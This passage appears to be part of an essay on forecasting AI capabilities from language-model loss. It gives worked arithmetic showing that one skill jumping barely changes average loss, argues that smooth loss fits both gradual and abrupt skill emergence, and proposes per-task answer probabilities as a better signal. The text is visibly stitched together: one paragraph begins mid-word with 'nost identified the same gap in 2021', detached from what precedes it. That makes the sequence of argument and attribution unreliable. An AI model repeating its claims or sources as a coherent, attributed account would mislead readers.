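Loss is a better common measure than parameter count because it reflects improvements in algorithms. But even loss was hard to extrapolate by date. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss in this record began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, when standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

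Even a forecaster who knew next year's loss could infer very little from it about any one simple task. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000 of the test text, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by only 4.6 / 100,000, or 0.000046. That is about 0.2% of a year's progress at the earlier, slower rate of 0.022 a year, which is too small to see on a graph.

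Average loss would also fall smoothly if many skills improved suddenly, each at a different model size. With a thousand such skills, the average loss would fall in a thousand tiny steps that look like a continuous line. Smooth loss therefore fits both Schaeffer and colleagues' view that skills improve gradually and the view that many of them arrive abruptly.

nost identified the same gap in 2021, in the argument that scaling would lead to general intelligence. It is one thing to show that loss will keep falling, and another to show that each affordable reduction brings a noticeable gain in ability. The gains people care about could be concentrated in a small part of the remaining loss.

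Average loss is more useful for forecasting when we already know the level of loss at which a skill appears, as Du and colleagues did for MMLU. But finding that level requires models that have already passed it, and it applies only to the same test text and a similar mixture of training data. OpenAI's record uses loss on code, and no one has established the level on that measure at which models can add two numbers or place a lamp to the left of a clock.

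For a single task, a better measure is the probability of the right answer to that task's own questions, alongside the probabilities of plausible wrong ones. In the example of 6 times 4, if 12 is more likely than 24 in small models but the gap narrows as model size increases, a forecaster could estimate the size at which 24 would become more likely.
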